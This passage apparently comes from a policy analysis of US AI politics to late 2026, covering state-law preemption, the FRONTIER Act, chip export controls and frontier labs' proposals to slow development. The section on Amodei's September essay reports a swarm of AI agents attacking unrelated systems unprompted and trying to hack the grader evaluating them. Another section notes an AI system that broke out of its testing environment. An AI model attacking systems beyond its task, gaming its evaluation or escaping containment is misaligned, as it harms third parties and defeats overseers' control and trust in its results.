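The provision also reached well beyond frontier AI. The committee's summary included automated decision systems, a category that covers software for screening job applicants. But the American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, an industry fact sheet, said a pause would affect only laws on the architecture, design or training of models.

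Opponents of the moratorium came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it in May, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed another in June. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws that protect minors. Most opponents were defending states' power to protect their residents and did not dispute the need to beat China. But Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, endorsed a moratorium after signing an AI law that he considered too complex.

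Anthropic's Dario Amodei did address China in a *New York Times* essay that June. He sympathized with the worry about competition and favored stricter chip export controls in response, but he thought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was too blunt. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who shared the populist distrust of large technology companies, was the decisive opponent. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, but abandoned the deal a day later. She argued that Congress should not block state protections before it had passed its own. Blackburn forced a vote on removing the provision, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

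### How to read the 99–1 vote

The vote count overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by defending it. Republicans needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote to pass the whole package later that day, so a few defectors could block any provision in it. The vote therefore does not measure how many senators found the argument about China unconvincing.

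The argument about China could not hold the Republican majority together, even though Cruz, a powerful committee chairman, backed it and the proposed bar on state AI laws was attached to the president's main domestic bill. To justify the bar by the danger of a Chinese lead, Cruz needed to show that state laws would slow American developers enough to matter. A senator could agree with him about China but doubt that the laws would have that effect, or think that protecting children was worth a small delay.

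The vote also does not show support for a freeze. Keeping state laws in force does not stop anyone from training a model, and the 99 senators included Cruz, who opposed restrictions much milder than a freeze. A senator could also believe that state rules do not threaten the American lead but that a year-long freeze would erase it.

### From the defense bill to an executive order

Republicans tried again that autumn to block states from enforcing AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language and looking to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. In *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, urged legislators to keep resisting.

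Industry continued to cite competition with China. Josh Vlasto, co-founder of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports preemption, told the news site TechCrunch of state laws, "It's going to slow us in the race against China." BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* carried the remark.

The Center for American Progress (2025) pointed out that some of the proposals now went further than a moratorium, which suspends state powers temporarily and need not replace them. These proposals would permanently preempt state law, replacing it with federal law. The center accepted that preemption can work when the federal law sets a minimum, citing the Clean Air Act, which lets states adopt stronger protections. Congress left the AI provision out of the defense bill, the second such failure that year.

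On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes it as the latest attempt to preempt state AI laws after attempts in Congress failed, and as controversial among Republicans too. Because a president cannot repeal a state law, the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Like Cruz, Trump justified the policy by citing a race with foreign adversaries.

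The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's populist supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, although his state's governor had supported a moratorium. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed a separate effort by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws. States kept legislating after the order, and Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law in 2026.

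### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models and required the largest labs to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. Both provisions would then have expired unless Congress renewed them. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), judged that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

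Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, also cited China in backing the draft Great American AI Act. She warned that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the compromise from industry, civil society and labor groups. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

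On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would restrict state laws on only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Unlike the draft's three-year bar, these restrictions have no expiry date, though some descriptions confuse the two. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets.

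In return, AI companies would take on federal duties that increase with their size. Each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
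| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a federally licensed verification body that reports at least every six months |

The bill would also give the secretary of commerce limited power to suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a weapon, a serious act without human oversight, or a model evading control.

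A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Developers not under an order could continue, so this would still not be a freeze. The section would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on that ground by any other route.

None of the six sponsors named China in their statements introducing the bill, though Houchin said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). She noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Houchin was using competition in July to support federal regulation, after citing it in June as a reason to limit state regulation.

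By September, OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements while supporting some state laws, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Would different state rules cost America its lead?

The best argument for preemption is that a lab normally trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules on training would in effect apply everywhere, and a lab could not comply with both California's rules and another state's if they were incompatible. An official of TechNet, an industry group, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026) that companies cannot build national systems fast enough to compete globally if expectations constantly diverge. A state that required its approval before each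 training run could cause a serious delay.

Small delays can also add up. Suppose state rules slow American progress by a constant percentage while Chinese developers keep their pace:

lead lost = percentage slowdown × time

A 2% slowdown would shorten the US lead over China by about a week in one year, but by 2.4 months over the ten years of Cruz's moratorium. Over that decade, a slowdown of just under 6% would erase a seven-month lead, and 2.5% would erase a three-month lead.

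But the existing state laws give little reason to expect a slowdown of even 2%. They mainly require companies to disclose and report, which they can do while training continues. Where the laws differ, a company can sometimes comply with all of them by meeting the strictest. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that the leading states are more likely to create a national standard in practice than a fifty-state patchwork. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for state and federal safety laws, but the three frontier laws support his point, since Illinois built on the efforts of California and New York.

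Even a real patchwork of state laws would burden the largest labs least. If all fifty states required separate audits at an illustrative $1 million a year each, the $50 million total would be 15% of annual AI spending for the smallest company in the bill's "large" group, but at most 1.5% for one in the "very large" group. Thierer is right to worry about start-ups, which matter to how widely Americans use AI, but small start-ups are not training the models that determine the lead over China.

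The FRONTIER Act is further evidence against the argument for a blanket bar. Its sponsors want America to stay ahead, yet they would require audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders, which go beyond California's disclosure rules. They evidently do not believe that such duties would make America fall behind. The concern about competition therefore justifies, at most, overriding state rules that conflict or that hold up training, not suspending state laws on hiring software for ten years.

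### The bill's status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is not law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), still listed no further action in early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a Democratic sponsor, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

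The prospects for AI legislation in Congress were poor more broadly. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. By the end of September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

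More than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed federal efforts to override their AI laws. Knapp feared that this dispute over preemption would keep oversight bills from passing, including the FRONTIER Act and Senator Josh Hawley's bill on testing AI systems. The states benefit from the deadlock because they keep their powers unless Congress acts.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

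## National-security hawks and the campaign to deny China chips

National-security hawks have concentrated on slowing Chinese developers, mainly by denying them the advanced chips that frontier models need, while supporters of preemption tried to protect the American lead by sparing American developers from state rules. Chip controls appeal to members of both parties, including some who want to slow AI development at home, but the controls have put hawks in conflict with Nvidia and parts of the Trump administration. In early December 2026, the three main chip bills were close to passing Congress, but none had become law.

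### Faster at home, slower in China

In November 2025, Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, put the hawks' program into a resolution. According to Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), the resolution had four cosponsors, two from each party, and affirmed that American dominance in AI is vital to prosperity and national security. The senators wanted American companies to build the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of models in the United States, and to have first claim on the best chips. They would let allies buy American chips, cloud services and models, but deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

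The program is incompatible with a freeze, even a mutual one, because it assumes that somebody will build the next generation of models. But the senators also described China's effort to catch up as a threat "hindered mainly by its lack of compute" (computing power), which weakens the usual objection to slowing down. If a shortage of chips is what holds China back, the American lead does not depend on speed alone.

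Coons's office put US computing power at 43 to 120 times China's, and Astral Codex Ten put it at about ten times. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, cites an AI leader at the Chinese company Alibaba who thought the American advantage might be 10 to 100 times. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. These figures probably measure different things. Coons's office based its range on the chips that each country and its partners produce, which would leave out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. But all the estimates are large, so it is surprising that the American lead in AI is only a few months.

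Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, argued for chip controls at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, in June 2026. *JUST IN* (2026), a news report on Banks's website, describes their view of an "indefinite race" with China. Mast called chips the keystone of the American position and assumed that any computing power sold for civilian use in China would also serve the Chinese military. Banks wanted a red line against the United States ever sending AI chips to China.

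Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, according to Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). But Bessent also saw the US lead as leverage, believing China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. Axios' *3 big conflicts in race against China* (2026) reports that he made the same argument in May when announcing that the two countries would set up some form of AI safety protocol.

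### Two accounts of China at the April 2026 hearing

On April 16, 2026, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Two witnesses gave different accounts of what China is trying to do, with different implications for a freeze.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that Beijing's goal is to put AI to use in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices, not to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, but the industry puts more effort into cheaper models, wide adoption and robots. It also has less money to spend on computing power than its US counterpart. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years,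 while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone.

If Chan is right, a mutual freeze might hurt Beijing less than many Americans assume, because Chinese companies could go on using their existing models, and wide use is what Beijing wants most. That helps the case for a mutual freeze, but hawks can use the same testimony to argue against a unilateral one. A unilateral freeze would stop the part of the contest where the United States is strongest, while China went on installing AI in factories and robots, where it has the advantage. Chinese labs could also keep training models, whatever their government's main goal.

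Mahmood described a more aggressive China. He cited a US intelligence assessment that the Communist Party hopes to dominate AI worldwide by 2030, and argued that China lacks the chips and talent to do so fairly. He described outright theft as well as distillation. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for taking more than two thousand pages about the company's AI work. Mahmood also worried about the theft of model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, because a thief could run the model immediately without paying to train it.

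The two witnesses disagreed about how much China's progress depends on copying. Mahmood thought Chinese AI rested largely on distillation. Chan thought distillation could improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to original techniques in Chinese research. He attributed China's ability to follow closely to a likely mix of efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. Of these, only distillation requires new American models, so Chan's account implies that *s*, the share of Chinese progress that depends on those models, is fairly small. The US would then lose close to a month of its lead for each month of a unilateral freeze. Mahmood's account implies a larger *s* and a slower loss. Chan's explanation therefore gives hawks a stronger argument against a freeze, although Mahmood's is more alarming.

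The theft of model weights is a separate problem, because it could erase the American lead in a day however fast the labs were moving. A freeze would not protect existing models, but it would stop labs from producing better ones to steal while they improved their security. Mahmood wanted Congress to improve security without a halt. He proposed a task force against distillation, protection for employees who report security flaws, and exercises in which the National Security Agency would probe labs' defenses. He also suggested letting the Department of War set binding minimum security standards for all large AI developers, including those that do not work for the Pentagon. That would be a substantial federal regulation, though the proposal came from a think tank close to Trump. He suggested giving CAISI, the government's AI testing office, $50 million to $100 million a year. It had received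 $30 million in total since 2023.

### Hawks against Nvidia and the White House

The administration has shared the hawks' aim of beating China but has often disagreed with them about chips. In April 2025 it announced a ban on selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits in US export rules. As Lawfare recounts, the administration reversed that decision a few months later and said in December that it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

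The first bill to divide the hawks from Nvidia was Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the defense bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced the vote in MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, so the bill had supporters beyond the hawks. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a "massive lobbying win". But Banks's office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the administration put the GAIN AI Act's core principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

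Later in December 2025, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares it to congressional oversight of arms sales, because the administration would have to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to review a license and could block it. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, opposed the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026), but Mast went ahead with a committee vote.

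By September 2026, Cotton, Banks and other Republican hawks were working with the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a longtime critic of large technology companies. Schumer accused Trump of handing China the technology it needed to win. The White House replied that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) also describes a letter to congressional leaders from industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. The groups argued that foreign customers would distrust American technology if government control over it even appeared to be growing. Anthropic, whose chief executive supports export controls, was the notable exception among the large AI companies.

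Conservatives also disagreed with each other about chip controls. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted Congress to leave the controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, for the American Enterprise Institute, argued that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

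Industry and the hawks accuse each other of helping China win, but sales figures suggest that licensed H200s matter less than either side implies. Roll Call reports that they brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Sales that small would hardly close China's gap with the United States, and Nvidia could lose them without serious harm. Smuggling and remote access to chips in other countries probably weaken the controls more, though nobody in the debate has reliably measured either.

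Smuggling dominated a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, where senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally but maintained that the company had complied with export law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang also argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad when the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable".

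### The chip bills in December 2026

Shortly before the hearing opened, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add the three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not signaled support for the bills before.

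| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote access to advanced chips; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Cleared to join the defense bill; not law |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared to join the defense bill; not law |
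| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls | Cleared to join the defense bill; not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in 2025 but left out of the final defense bill; partly adopted in a 2026 rule |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March and advanced versions of the other two bills with bipartisan support. But bargaining weakened the bills. *Tech* (2026), another news report on Senator Jim Banks' site, says that senators shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. After the Dutch objected on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, the MATCH Act was revised to allow servicing in China with US permission instead of prohibiting it. Beijing objected to all three bills,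 and Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) described their addition to the Senate's defense bill in July as an escalation of the technology rivalry.

All this gives chip control much broader support than a freeze. At the December hearing, Warren said she wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI and planned to fight for that in the next Congress (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She added that, whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had not met anyone in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. A senator can vote for the chip bills for that reason without deciding whether American labs should slow down.

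### Ro Khanna and an agreement on inspections

Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, wants the United States to negotiate with China as well as compete with it. During the Chinese president's visit to Washington in September 2026, Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He was not asking for a freeze, since countries can agree on safety tests and continue training AI models. But a mutual freeze would also need inspections, so the agreement he wants could make a freeze easier to negotiate later.

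Khanna's disagreement with Mast and Banks is partly about trust. Mast assumes that China will turn any civilian chip to military use, which leaves little reason to expect it to cooperate honestly with inspectors. Khanna's proposal does not depend on China's goodwill if the inspections work, but they may be hard to design. Bessent's position falls between the two, since he was willing to discuss safety with Beijing but thought that the United States had to stay ahead for such talks to be possible.

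The tracking in the Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers, but a record of where advanced chips are could also help inspectors find large training sites. It would cover only exported American chips, however. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. As the Chinese share grows, tracking American chips will reveal less about Chinese AI, and an agreement will depend more on access that only Beijing can grant.

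### Could chip controls make room for a slowdown?

Chip controls are meant to extend the American lead, which would let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind. Hawks and supporters of a slowdown could therefore want the same chip policy for different reasons.

The effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose that controls hold Chinese developers to a fraction *c* of the American pace. While American companies keep working normally, the lead grows by 1 − *c* months every month. During an American freeze, it shrinks by *c* months every month. The freeze can last this long before China draws level:

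longest freeze = lead at the start ÷ *c*

Controls thus first widen the lead and then slow its loss. In the table, the United States starts with a seven-month lead, applies the controls for a year, and then begins a unilateral freeze.

| China's pace under controls | Lead after one year | Longest freeze before China is level |
|---|---|---|
| Same as America's | 7 months | 7 months |
| 80% of America's | 9.4 months | About 12 months |
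| 50% of America's | 13 months | 26 months |

The same reasoning supports pacing. If chip controls held China to 80% of the normal American pace, American companies could slow by a fifth without losing any of their lead for as long as the controls worked.

Past experience gives little reason to count on *c* being as low as 80%. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. At 80% of the American pace, Chinese developers would have fallen about seven months further behind over the next three years. But Epoch AI's average lag since 2023 and CAISI's estimate for May 2026 differ by only about a month, so China has roughly kept pace despite the controls. China might have caught up without them, so this does not prove that the controls failed, but it suggests they have done more to preserve the American lead than to widen it.

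Chan thinks export controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run. Chinese foundries aim to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) a year within one or two years, though poor yields and restrictions on equipment still hold them back. If he is right, the best time for a slowdown would be early, while Chinese companies are still short of chips. If a government waited for a much longer lead, the controls might no longer work by then.

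Some hawks accept part of this reasoning. Mast argued at the Hudson Institute that even a six-day lead matters, because the leading country can use its model to find and plug security holes before a Chinese model exploits them. That is a reason to use the lead for safety, but a company can do what he describes by delaying a model's release, without slowing the training of the next one. Axios reports that Banks, in a May letter to administration officials, called AI policy difficult because of a "dual mandate" to win the race while dealing with critical security challenges. Neither statement amounts to support for a freeze. Warren wants both chip controls and restraint at home, but she is more a critic of the AI companies than a hawk.

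Other hawks reject restraint because they think the United States is more likely to move too slowly than too fast. At an earlier hearing of the China committee, Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether pursuing safety might make the country lose the race. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, replied that he worried more about Americans agonizing over possible dangers. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Beijing's agreement in May 2026 to hold formal talks on AI governance is some evidence against that suspicion, although a government can join talks without intending to slow down.

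The disagreement also depends on what kind of race hawks imagine. Scott told the December hearing that there would be a winner and that sitting out was not an option. If the race has a finish line and nobody knows how close it is, any month spent on safety could decide the outcome. Slowing down is less risky in Mast's indefinite race, since the United States could later rebuild its lead. But Mast wants to get further ahead, not just stay ahead, and a hawk with that aim would never consider the lead long enough to give any of it up.

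## The frontier labs' call to slow down, July to December 2026

Like the hawks, Dario Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, but in September 2026 he proposed using part of the American lead to work on safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him, with differing degrees of commitment.

Until then, the labs had mostly cited China in Washington for other purposes. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing that Chinese developers would benefit if American ones had to comply with them. Anthropic cited the race with China to argue for export controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly advanced model in early 2025, Amodei wrote that chip controls were needed to keep China from taking a "commanding lead on the global stage", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI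 Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said that Anthropic was the only frontier company that refused to serve any firm, anywhere in the world, whose majority owners were based in China.

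In OpenAI's version of the argument, any delay to American companies is a gain for Chinese ones, so there is little room for a slowdown. Anthropic's version allows more delay, as long as China is short of chips.

### The employees' letter

Employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. The 1,134 signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and oversight needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Automated AI development means AI research that AI systems largely do themselves.

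The letter's many senior signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, in case AI advanced faster than its developers could keep up with, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagree about when to slow down, or whether it will ever be necessary, could all sign such a modest request, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown. The argument about a race with China also had little force against the request, because the signatories wanted the effort to be international.

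### Amodei's September essay

Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew 170 million views, according to Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026).

One of Amodei's two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then help even more. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

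The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an AI start-up. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried about what more capable agents could do if they were equally misaligned. He thought that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

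The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend. The forecast about the internet is much less certain, because it depends on how fast AI abilities grow and how well defenders use them.

Amodei also said he had not favored a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little about alignment from the models of that time, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

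His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, from organizations such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
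2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements could be legally difficult. (Antitrust law is generally hostile to competitors who agree to hold back their products.)
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

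Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. But it had recently decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

In an interview that weekend, Amodei described exponential progress as a warning sign (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a fuller Chinese account by 龙, reports him adding that slowing down did not mean panicking or switching everything off. He suggested that embedded evaluators could tell a company what pace they could keep up with, which might help set an upper limit on its speed. He also rejected a complete ban on superintelligence because it would mean giving up medical breakthroughs.

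### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy could gain time without giving up the US lead in AI. Bauschard quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Bessent had warned days earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Amodei therefore wanted democracies to slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

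That limit is hard to reconcile with his hope for an extra year or two. The evidence suggests an American lead of three to eight months. If a slowdown delayed American labs by a year in reaching a critical level of capability, and Chinese labs kept their usual pace, the Chinese labs would reach it first, by four to nine months. Under Amodei's rule, American labs acting without China can therefore gain at most eight months, and perhaps only three.

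The rest of the time has to come from slowing China. Chip controls could contribute, but they would have to work better than they have so far. China has roughly kept pace since 2023, and even controls that held its developers to 80% of the American pace for a year would widen a seven-month lead to only about 9.4 months. The other option is an agreement with Beijing. Amodei listed global coordination last and warned that some of his steps might be much harder than others, but his plan probably cannot provide the extra year without such an agreement.

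Embedded evaluators and coordination among American companies are worth having even if China refuses. A slowdown of a few months would let researchers fix some known problems, and evaluators could catch dangerous practices without slowing anyone much.

### The November proposals

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a federal law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement to keep it from running its full course, and would slow frontier development as a whole. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

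Such a wait is much milder than a freeze of the same length, because the company could continue its research with older models. Suppose that the new model would multiply the speed of research by *g*. Work that takes the full waiting period with the older model would have taken only 1/*g* of that time with the new one, so:

delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*g*)

If the new model made research 25% faster, a 90-day wait would delay the next model by 18 days. If it doubled the speed, the delay would be 45 days. Two such delays in a year would total 90 days, about as long as the shortest estimates of the American lead. The rule would slow labs only a little while AI contributed modestly to research, but much more if recursive self-improvement greatly sped research up, which is when Amodei most wants labs to slow down. Whether the lead shrank would depend on how fast Chinese labs were automating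 their own research.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it also put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the postponement was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no specific security incident had prompted it. On the same assumptions, a 14-day wait delays the next model by only three to seven days, much less than the postponement does. A company that waits alone can fall behind its American rivals, which is presumably one reason Anthropic chose a much shorter period than the one Amodei wants in law.

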